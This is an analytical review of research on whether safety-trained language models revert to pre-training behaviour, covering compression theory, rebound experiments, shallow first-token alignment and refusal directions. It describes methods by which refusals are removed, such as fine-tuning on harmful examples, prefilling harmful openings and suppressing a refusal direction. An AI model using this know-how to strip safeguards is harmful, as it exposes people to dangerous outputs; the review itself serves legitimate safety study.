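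The theorem doesn't support elasticity under a different definition of the compression rate either. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* redefines the rate as the entropy of the data (the shortest possible average code length) divided by the average code length that the model achieves, so a higher rate means better compression. With independent data, the theorem's two inequalities hold under this definition, but they now mean that the alignment data have become easier to compress, whereas elasticity requires them to become harder to compress.

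Ji and colleagues also state a version of the theorem that is closer to real training data. It assumes that the pre-training data have three independent parts. One has the same distribution as the alignment data, another has the same distribution as the new data, and the third differs from both. This assumption is plausible, since the web contains both polite refusals and customer letters.

The alignment rate still changes k times as much as the pre-training rate, but which one rises and which one falls depends on the sizes of the parts. In the example with k = 10, if the three parts are equal, the pre-training rate changes by −0.0008 and the alignment rate by +0.0083, as the theorem claims. If the unrelated part makes up 80% of the pre-training data and the other two 10% each, the changes are +0.0007 and −0.0067, and the theorem fails again.

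So the compression argument supports only the claim that, if the new data sufficiently resemble the pre-training data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens k times as much as its fit to the pre-training data improves. An ordinary fine-tuning dataset of business letters may well meet this condition, because it has far more in common with web text than with a collection of refusals. But someone would have to measure the resemblance to know, because it can't be determined from the sizes of the datasets alone.

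### Does resemblance work this way in practice?

In the compression model, new data that resemble the alignment data should strengthen alignment. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments that seem to show the opposite. When the fine-tuning data were very similar to the safety training data, the safeguards weakened significantly and the models became easier to jailbreak. Models fine-tuned on less similar data were more robust, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33% lower.

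The study measured a different kind of similarity from the one in the compression model, though. It compared representations, which are the numerical summaries a model forms of a text. Two texts can have similar representations because they share a subject or a format, even if one contains a refusal and the other a helpful answer. In the compression model, datasets are similar only if they contain the same responses in similar proportions. A set of harmful questions with full answers could therefore have representations similar to those of the safety data, even though its responses contradict the responses in that data.

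The experiments make the theorem harder to apply, though they don't refute it. A company can't use the theorem and a general measure of similarity to predict whether a customer's dataset will weaken its model.

### Training on one dataset after another

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the data together, so the order of training makes no difference. A developer could do the safety training before the pre-training and end up with the same model. Real training goes through the datasets in sequence, and ordinary fine-tuning measures errors only on the new examples, not on the old data.

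This changes the size of the effects enormously. Suppose that the pre-training data would lead a model to refuse harmful requests half the time, and that every safety example is a refusal. With k at 3,000, refusals make up

$$\frac{3000\times0.5+1}{3001}\approx50.02\%$$

of the pooled responses. Joint compression would thus produce a model that safety training had hardly changed. In fact, Olmo 3 already did well on safety tests after supervised fine-tuning. One could reply that the web contains few harmful requests in the format of a chat, so that safety data make up a much larger share of the relevant examples. That is probably true, but then k should be the ratio for those examples and not for the whole datasets, and it might be far below 3,000.

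The predicted effect of new data is also tiny. If we accept the published proof as written, the alignment rate rises by about 1/(k + 1) per unit of l. With k at 3,000 and new data one hundredth the size of the alignment data, the average code length grows by about three millionths. In the experiment on Llama2-7B, however, several hundred unsafe examples were enough to remove a KL divergence of more than 0.2. According to the theorem, one of the two changes is much larger than the other, but in a jointly trained model both would be too small to notice.

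Sequential training explains why a small dataset can have a large effect, since the model is learning from nothing else at the time. It doesn't explain why the model should move back toward its pre-training behaviour in particular. An aligned model trained on chess commentary might instead become a model of chess commentary. To show that further training tends to restore pre-training behaviour, a theory would have to describe how the weights change during training and which earlier changes they preserve, but the compression theorem doesn't include weights or training steps.

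For the same reason, the theorem can't support claims about a model's internals. It concerns how often responses occur in datasets, and two models that work completely differently inside would have the same compression rates if they gave the same probabilities. *ACL 2025 Best Paper*, a blog post about the work, presents elasticity as the idea that alignment training leaves the model's internal representations largely as they were and only shifts its outputs for a while, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

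### Limitations that the paper acknowledges

Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory and call for empirical studies of the real distribution. The factor k would still hold whatever those studies found. The direction is less certain, because it depends on how the datasets are related.

They come closer to that problem in an appendix on practical uses, where they write that real datasets often have mixed features, which makes it difficult to separate the data into the independent datasets that the theorem requires. They present this as an obstacle to building algorithms on the theory. It is also an obstacle to the theorem's main claim, because fully independent datasets give the wrong sign, and getting the right one requires a particular kind of overlap.

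As a further approximation, the proof treats the values of x for different responses as independent, although the probabilities in a dataset must add up to 1. Ji and colleagues point this out and argue that it hardly matters when the tree has many end markers. Their argument seems reasonable, and the approximation is unrelated to the sign error.

They also hope the theorem can be used for planning. A developer adding a new goal to an aligned model could calculate how much data to use without losing the earlier goals, and could keep the amounts of data for different goals as similar as possible. Similar amounts would reduce k, and so reduce the difference in how strongly new data affect each goal. But this calculation depends on the sign as well as the ratio. With the wrong sign, a developer could predict a loss where the theory implies a gain, and add safety data to correct for it.

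Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment. They also leave open how much training data a model needs before elasticity appears, and whether the effect keeps growing with model size.

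## Do retrained models return to their earlier behaviour?

Reverse training quickly brings aligned models back to their earlier scores for safety or sentiment. It doesn't fully restore the base model, and experiments so far don't show that pre-training causes the return. Compression theory can't settle whether it does, because the direction of the theory's predictions depends on the new data. The case for elasticity therefore depends on experiments. Ji and colleagues tested the two parts of elasticity, resistance and rebound, separately.

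### Is it easier to train a model backwards?

Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist alignment by fine-tuning a base model on one dataset and saving a snapshot after each third of it. Each snapshot then replied to prompts from outside the training data. They trained earlier snapshots on later ones' replies (forward training) and later snapshots on earlier ones' replies (backward training). If models resist alignment, backward training should be easier and produce a lower training loss (the average prediction error during training).

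These are the losses for Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions:

| Snapshot in training | Learning from snapshot 1 | Learning from snapshot 2 | Learning from snapshot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 | – | 0.2018 | 0.2346 |
| Snapshot 2 | 0.1589 | – | 0.2143 |
| Snapshot 3 | 0.1666 | 0.1953 | – |

Ji and colleagues trained later snapshots of a model on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the replies of later ones. They compared the two directions for three pairs of snapshots, three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and three datasets, which covered general instructions, truthfulness and safety. Backward training, from the later snapshot towards the earlier one, had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. In one comparison of snapshots 1 and 2, the loss was 0.1589 for backward training and 0.2018 for forward training. The gap ranged from 0.1% to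 30%, with a median of about 8% overall but only about 3% on the safety data.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that something is pulling the model backwards. The loss on a dataset D has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(D)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy H(D) is the error that even a perfect model of the replies would make, and the KL divergence is the extra error a model makes because its distribution differs from that of the replies. If snapshot 1's replies are more formulaic than snapshot 2's, they have lower entropy and would be easier for any model to predict.

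The published losses allow a fairer comparison, because snapshots 1 and 3 both learned from snapshot 2's replies. The text, and therefore its entropy, is the same in both cases. In the table, the loss is 0.1953 going backwards from snapshot 3 and 0.2018 going forwards from snapshot 1. Backward training gives a lower loss in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with Llama2-13B on Alpaca as the exception. Easier text therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, although comparing losses on the same text shrinks the gap in this example from 21% to 3%.

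Ji and colleagues partly address this by measuring KL divergence, which leaves out the entropy of the text, on more closely spaced snapshots of Llama2-7B. Between the first two snapshots, it was 0.2796 for backward training and 0.4568 for forward training, and between the second and third, it was 0.2752 and 0.3778. They describe the measure as a change in relative KL divergence and treat a smaller value as an easier move. That is plausible if the figure is the distance remaining to the target, but their description doesn't make this certain.

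Neither comparison rules out an explanation based on memory. Snapshot 3 was trained on all the data used to train snapshot 2, but snapshot 1 wasn't trained on the second third of the dataset. Snapshot 2's replies may simply be closer to the data snapshot 3 was trained on.

Ji and colleagues considered a similar objection, that earlier learning helps with later learning. If so, they argue, snapshot 2 should learn snapshot 3's replies more easily than snapshot 1 does, and they report that the Alpaca results don't support this. But most of their figures fit the objection, since snapshot 2 had the lower loss in seven of the nine combinations, including Llama2-7B on Alpaca (0.2143, against 0.2346 for snapshot 1). The exceptions were the two other models on Alpaca.

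All the snapshots also come from the same fine-tuning run, and none of the comparisons involves training a model back to its base model. The results make it likely that a model can return to its recent behaviour more easily than it can learn new behaviour, but they don't show that pre-training is the reason.

### Do strongly aligned models fall back faster?

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In the sentiment task, the models continued film reviews from their first few words, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that were positive. In the safety task, the positive examples were safe replies and the negative ones were unsafe, and another model scored the trained models' answers for safety.

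Models with more positive training started with better scores but lost them faster once the negative training began, and ended up scoring worse than models with less positive training. The scores fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, because by then the models were close to their pre-training behaviour.

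Ordinary learning could produce much of this pattern. A model that nearly always gives safe replies makes large errors on unsafe examples, and large errors cause large changes to the weights. The fall must also slow eventually, since a score can't drop forever.

It is harder to explain why the more aligned models ended up lower. If two models learn from the same negative examples, we would expect the one that starts higher to take longer to reach a given level, not to fall below the other. This crossing is the best evidence for rebound in these tests, and it agrees with the KL experiment described earlier, in which models with more safety training needed fewer unsafe examples to return to their earlier behaviour.

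The same pattern appeared when Ji and colleagues reversed the order of the sentiment data, so rebound does not depend on the earlier behaviour being bad.

Ji and colleagues also tried four kinds of preference training on Llama2-7B: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and three methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model (DPO, KTO and SimPO). All four produced a similar decline, which was faster after more positive training. But they used these methods only in the reversing step. The first step was always supervised fine-tuning, because they considered reinforcement learning unsuitable for a raw base model. The experiment therefore shows that several methods can reverse supervised fine-tuning, but not how easily preference training can be reversed. The Peking University project page lists the result under "Algorithmic Independence", which is a broader claim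 than the experiment supports.

### Does rebound grow with the model and its pre-training?

Ji and colleagues ran the same two tasks on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell later. On the sentiment task, this trend also held when they used DPO for the reversal and when they reversed the order of the data.

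If this trend continued, the largest models would be the easiest to return to their earlier behaviour. But larger models often learn more from each example, so they might change faster under any kind of training. To test this, researchers could train models of each size on behaviour that is new to them and compare the speed of that change with the speed of the return. Ji and colleagues did not run this test.

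Ji and colleagues tested the role of pre-training volume on TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released snapshots from different points in its pre-training. This let them vary the amount of pre-training while keeping the architecture the same. With 0.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, the effect was nearly absent, and more negative examples hardly changed how positive the outputs were. At 0.5 trillion it was clear, and it kept growing up to 3 trillion. They infer that the effect becomes noticeable between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens, but they had no snapshots in between to narrow the range.

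The explanation based on data volume doesn't easily account for the near absence of the effect at 0.1 trillion tokens. If an alignment example has about 100 tokens, then 10,000 examples contain a million tokens, and even the earliest snapshot had 100,000 times as much pre-training data. If the effect depended on that ratio, it should already have been strong. Perhaps a model at such an early stage can't yet learn much from a few thousand examples, in which case the experiment measures how well the model learns rather than how strongly its pre-training pulls it back to its earlier behaviour.

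The rebound tests used only small, old models. None has more than about 7 billion weights, and Llama2 came out in 2023. The results from three sizes of Qwen and one pre-training run of TinyLlama show a trend, but they aren't enough to estimate how strong the effect would be in the largest models of 2026.

### Alignment as a balance of two forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong offer a theory that, unlike the compression theory, includes training steps. They define a model's alignment score S as the probability that its reply to a random prompt belongs to a chosen set of aligned replies. The set can contain safe replies, positive reviews or anything else a judge can recognise. They calculate how one small step of fine-tuning changes S.

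The simplest case has replies of a single token and an "identity kernel", which means that training on one token raises the model's internal score for that token only. Let a be the current probability of an aligned reply. Let $u_i$ be the share of token i among the model's aligned replies, $v_i$ its share among the other replies, and $p_i$ its share in the training data. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the change in the score is approximately

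$$\Delta S=\eta\,a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i(u_i-v_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,a\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2+(1-a)\sum_i v_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on whether the training data look more like the model's aligned replies or its other replies, while the rebound force depends only on the model's current replies. The sums of squares in the rebound force measure how little those replies vary. For the aligned replies, the sum is 1 if every refusal begins with the same word and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten opening words.

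For example, suppose that a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise begins with "Sure" or "Here", each equally often. Somebody trains it on data that contain only "Sure" and "Here", in equal amounts. The driving force is then −0.5, and the rebound force depends on the variety of the refusals:

| Refusals | Rebound force | Driving force | Change in S, per unit of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same word | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.85 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
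| ten words, equally often | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.04 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The model with only one way to refuse loses its refusals about two and a half times as fast. The formula can also give a positive rebound force, which pushes a model back towards refusing. The force is +0.85 if a model complies 90% of the time, always with the same word, and splits its refusals evenly between two words.

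The name "rebound force" can mislead, because the force acts only during training. If the training data match the model's own replies exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound force and the score stays where it is. The formula also contains no base model. Its rebound force is zero when

$$a=\frac{\sum_i v_i^2}{\sum_i u_i^2+\sum_i v_i^2}$$

With the sums in the example, the model with one refusal word refuses 33% of the time and the model with ten refuses 83% of the time. Neither percentage depends on how often the model refused before its safety training.

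The simple case doesn't predict that the most strongly aligned models fall fastest, either, because the factor a(1 − a) shrinks as a approaches 1. If the model with one refusal word refused 99% of the time instead of 90%, its rebound force would be larger, but its score would at first fall only about an eighth as fast. Training over many steps and whole replies may behave differently.

The full theory covers longer replies and replaces the identity kernel with one that describes how training on one text affects the model's predictions for another. It assumes that the relative strengths of these effects stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large language model, so their experiments test only whether models behave broadly as the theory predicts. They also restrict the theory to supervised fine-tuning with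 limited data.

### Fast reversal and faster relearning

Huang and colleagues tested three newer base models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. After briefly training each model to follow instructions, they trained it towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite, with 8,192 examples available for each stage. They ran each experiment three times.

Safety scores quickly returned to their starting level, however long the first stage lasted. This confirms that the fast return also occurs in newer models, but not that more alignment makes it faster. Because the two datasets were the same size, the experiment didn't test the size condition for inverse alignment.

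The same happened to misaligned models. Huang and colleagues trained models on incorrect or harmful advice until they misbehaved broadly, then trained them on good advice. A few steps of the second training removed most of the misbehaviour. Both theories predict this result. According to the elasticity account, a model returns to its base state whether the fine-tuning made it better or worse.

Another experiment separates the two theories better. Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse one list of harmful requests, using four sets of replies with increasing variety:

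- a single fixed refusal
- ten stock refusals
- refusals that another model had written for each request
- those same refusals rewritten in ten different styles

The models with narrower training reached lower safety scores. When Huang and colleagues compared models with equal scores, those with narrower training still lost their safety faster in the second stage, whether the new data were harmful or ordinary instructions.

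A theory based only on the volume of data doesn't predict this result, since all four sets covered the same requests. Stock refusals are much shorter than refusals written for each request, so the narrower sets would have contained fewer tokens. But that can't explain a difference between the set with one stock refusal and the set with ten, which were about the same size. The practical lesson for developers is to teach refusals in varied ways.

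Huang and colleagues also added a third stage, in which they retrained the models on the first dataset. They started this stage from snapshots whose scores matched those of the original model, within 0.005 for safety and sentiment and 0.03 for misalignment, so that all of them behaved alike at the start. Models that had spent longer on the first stage still relearned its behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect, and they found it for safety, misalignment, and both positive and negative film reviews.

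A model that has lost its safety training may need relatively little retraining to recover it. But a model repaired after harmful training may also become harmful again after a few more training steps, and a test of its current behaviour wouldn't reveal this.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Huang and colleagues then looked for remains of the first stage in models whose behaviour was back at its starting level. For Gemma-2-2B, they measured the average log-probability per token that these models gave to the first dataset. In one of the three runs on safety, the results were:

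| Length of the first stage (steps) | Log-probability per token | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | −1.376 | 25% |
| 128 | −1.152 | 32% |
| 256 | −1.103 | 33% |
| 512 | −1.064 | 35% |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | 35% |

Reverse training restored the base model's safety score but not its probabilities, so the retrained model had not simply returned to the base model. The other runs and tasks gave similar results, though the differences were smaller for film reviews and the misalignment results were noisier.

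Huang and colleagues compare the retrained models only with one another and with the base model. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a model trained only on the second dataset, which would show how much of the trace comes from the first. Training on the second dataset could by itself have raised the probability of the first, because the two are similar. Both contain film reviews in one case, and in the other, safe and unsafe replies to the same requests share their subject and some of their words. Models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage, which would make the probability rise with the length of the first stage.

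This problem is less serious for faster relearning, because all the models in that comparison had gone through both stages. But the second stage may have differed in length there too, so some of the problem remains.

| Question | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the return? | the much larger volume of pre-training data | the narrowness of the model's current replies, together with the new data |
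| Does longer alignment speed it up? | yes | the return is fast whatever the length |
| What is left of the earlier training? | little, since the model returns to its pre-training distribution | traces that speed up relearning |
| Does the volume of pre-training matter? | yes, more pre-training means more rebound | the theory doesn't cover pre-training |

The disagreement about the length of alignment training may come partly from differences in measurement. Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples and compared models after fixed amounts of reverse training, whereas Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps and tracked scores until they returned to the baseline. The disagreement about traces is more fundamental. Elasticity could still be true of behaviour, but the probabilities don't fit the stronger claim that the whole model returns to its earlier state.

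Huang and colleagues present their mechanism as a possible complement to elasticity, which seems fair. Their theory accounts for the effect of narrow training data, which the volume of data can't easily explain. But it doesn't explain the TinyLlama results, because it doesn't cover how pre-training shapes the kernel or the model's first replies.

### Tests by other researchers

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* contains a partial test of where models go during ordinary fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on harmless instructions. They selected examples by the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly an example would change the weights. Then they measured the KL divergence of the results from both the pre-trained model and the aligned one:

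| Model | Examples | Distance from pre-trained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to its pre-trained version and further from its aligned one. Elasticity predicts this, and it happened without anyone deliberately training the models in reverse. But the return was far from complete, and the Llama model was still much closer to its aligned version than to its pre-trained one. The table doesn't give the original distance between the two versions, so we can't calculate what fraction of the way back either model went.

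Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients were related to the direction from the aligned weights to the pre-trained weights. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients lined up more closely with this direction, but the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no relation in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

Evidence from models' activations also suggests that fine-tuning can change behaviour more than the internal representations behind it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on eight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the aligned model, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions. The probe could still distinguish the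 requests even where refusals had weakened. But in seven of the eight models, the runs that ended with weaker refusals had already kept less of the probe's signal after 25 of 200 training steps than the runs that kept their refusals.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing the information it would need to refuse them. That information may not be a trace of safety training, because a base model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after reading so much text about harm.

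None of these later studies repeats the tests of model size or pre-training volume, so the claim that models rebound more strongly when they are larger or pre-trained on more data still depends on the original experiments with Qwen and TinyLlama.

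## Where in the model does safety training take hold?

Safety training may be easy to undo because it changes little of the model. If it altered only the style of the replies, their first few words or a small part of the network, a small dataset could reverse the change even if the model had no tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour. Researchers have looked for such a shallow change in several places. Some compare models before and after safety training, which shows only correlation. Others alter one part of a model and observe the effect on its replies, which gives evidence of causation.

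### Does safety training teach only a style?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples. In 43% of comparisons, human raters judged its replies at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

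Only 13 of the examples showed the model how to refuse a harmful request. It still replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. A handful of examples may be enough to teach a model how to refuse but not when to refuse. It is also unclear how many of the prompts the model would have handled safely without the 13 examples.

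If the hypothesis is right about safety, a little further training could restore a style that uses the harmful knowledge the model learned in pre-training. Unlike elasticity, though, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that training on unrelated data would restore the base model's style in particular.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call it "at best, an over-simplification". They found that reasoning kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, and that suitable training helped models use knowledge from outside their pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a more precise version of the claim. It defines the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and scores at least δ:

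$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis then means that, given a pre-trained model, many difficult tasks need only a short program. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. Very little information can therefore produce most of the improvement, while the last few points may take far more, which fits what Raghavendra and colleagues observed.

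Those tests covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not safety. The useful measure for inverse alignment would be the length of the shortest program that makes an aligned model behave like its base model. Even if a short program can add refusals, the program needed to remove them may be longer.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that adjusted only the final step of a base model, which turns activations into token probabilities. This was enough to make the model safe and non-toxic on the paper's tests, but it left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. This causal result suggests that safety is more superficial than other parts of alignment. It shows that such a small change can produce refusals, but it doesn't show that ordinary safety training is limited to such a change.

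### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by help, so safety training only had to make the model likely to open with a refusal.

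Suppose that a reply to a harmful request begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and that replies beginning with "Sorry" are never harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then

$$P(\text{harmful})=P(\text{Sure})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{Sure})$$

Two aligned models can reach the same result in different ways:

| Model | Begins with "Sure" | Harmful after "Sure" | Harmful answers | Harmful answers if "Sure" returns to 50% |
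|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Shallow alignment | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 40% |
| Deeper alignment | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 4% |

Both aligned models give harmful answers 0.8% of the time, so an ordinary safety test can't distinguish them. But if later fine-tuning restores only the base model's first token, the shallow model loses all its safety, while the deeper one keeps most of it.

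Training on harmful answers would also act mainly on that first token. The shallow model's error on "Sure" is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.22 for the harmful continuation. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, the errors and the resulting changes to its predictions were likewise largest at the start of the reply.

These measurements are correlational, but two interventions support the same account. The chat model continued a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when given its first five tokens, and in 57.0% when given the first forty. Qi and colleagues also repeated the harmful training while keeping the probabilities of the model's first few tokens close to their original values. Afterwards, 4.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training on the same examples. The opening tokens therefore have a large causal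 role in how fine-tuning removes refusals.

The first few tokens of a reply only partly explain why safety training can be undone. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which cut its rate of harmful continuations after forty harmful tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also lost less safety in benign fine-tuning, but deliberate training on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

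### Why does the change stop so early?

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety data contain almost no replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, since people don't naturally write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for this, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening to learn from.

In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that next-token training itself leaves safety training incomplete in the later parts of a reply. On their account, early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, and the signal fades for later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 some twenty tokens later.

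This explanation seems incomplete, because pre-training uses the same kind of loss and teaches models to predict late tokens well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models. Shallow safety can evidently be avoided even when models are trained one token at a time.

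Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by counting "base-favoured tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 near the start of replies and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. These counts are hard to interpret because any two different probability distributions have some base-favoured tokens, since probabilities add up to 1, and because the count was highest at the start, where safety training had changed the model most. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to alignment.

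Their intervention is stronger evidence. Making base-favoured tokens less likely during generation made the model safer, cutting its harmful continuations after a forced opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. But it also pushed the KL divergence to between 6 and 10, far beyond the aligned model's own level, so the result doesn't show that a fading training signal caused the original weakness.

The model may still have the information it needs to stop when it is partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a probe that detects harmfulness when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The probe's signal became clearer the further the model had gone into a harmful answer. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the earlier finding that harmful requests remain distinguishable inside models whose refusals have weakened.

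### One direction, or many?

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that suppressing one direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, while strengthening it made models refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence that refusal depends on that direction. If fine-tuning disturbs it, a model could stop refusing while keeping its knowledge and general abilities.

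Later studies, cited in *Minionese* (2026), found many directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for whether a request is harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of questions too vague to answer. The directions for these kinds of refusal typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal. When the safety direction was suppressed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they should decline for reasons other than safety, so that direction doesn't control every refusal.

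Weights throughout the model can contribute to a narrow direction in the activations, so finding one doesn't imply that safety occupies a small, separate set of weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights, then restricted later training to those directions. Compared with training along random directions, mathematics training improved mathematics more, and harmful training increased harmfulness more. The main directions seemed to make any kind of learning more effective.

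The advantage over random directions was sometimes small. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness reached 3.66 out of 5 along the main directions and about 3.55 along random ones. But a second experiment is also evidence against a separate safety region. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change along the main directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They also compared the weight changes from harmful, safety and useful training, and the harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair.

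Their activation tests also found that harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping regions. One direction could still control refusal, because two groups can overlap in most respects and differ in one. Their evidence applies only to linear subspaces (sets of directions through the space of weights or activations), so safety could still have its own, more complicated structure.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used a different measure and found a narrower structure. They estimated how sensitive refusals and science answers were to small weight changes. The most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. After benign fine-tuning on 100 examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science answers. This would explain why refusals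 can collapse while other skills stay mostly intact, but the evidence is only correlational.

In a follow-up causal test, copying the aligned model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal words and compliance words. This result alone doesn't show that the change occurs late in the network. Last-layer activations feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying them transfers nearly the whole prediction, wherever the difference arose. The smaller effect of copying activations from earlier layers is better evidence for a late change.

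### How many layers does safety training reach?

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, test most directly how deep in the model safety training takes hold. They ran a base model and its aligned version on the same text. At a chosen layer, they replaced the aligned model's activations with the base model's, then ran the aligned model's remaining layers. They did this for every token of the reply, which is equivalent to joining the base model's early layers to the aligned model's later ones.

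The later layers had never learned to restore a refusal from the base model's activations, but they might have done so anyway, or produced nonsense. Instead, the combined models tended to behave like the base model, usually in fluent text. Sharma and Trivedi call this representational inertia. They tested 100 harmful requests on six pairs of models and located the depth at which the refusal rate was halfway between the aligned and base levels:

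| Model | Halfway point, as share of depth | Eventual effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | fell almost to zero |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | fell almost to zero |
| OLMo-2-13B | 35% | fell by almost half |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | smallest fall |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | fell by almost half |
| Tülu-3-8B | 88% | fell by almost half |

Replacing the activations at the end of the model must give nearly the base model's behaviour, because almost none of the aligned model runs afterwards. An early halfway point is more informative. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, more than two thirds of the aligned layers still ran after the replacement but did not restore the refusals. The effect was weak in Qwen2.5-14B because its base model already refused many of the requests, which left little safety behaviour to reverse.

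The exact depths are less certain than the table suggests. The figures exclude broken or irrelevant replies, which made up about half of Llama-2-7B's output beyond 30% of its depth. In a further analysis, Sharma and Trivedi place the change earlier in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, at about 61% and 69% of their depth.

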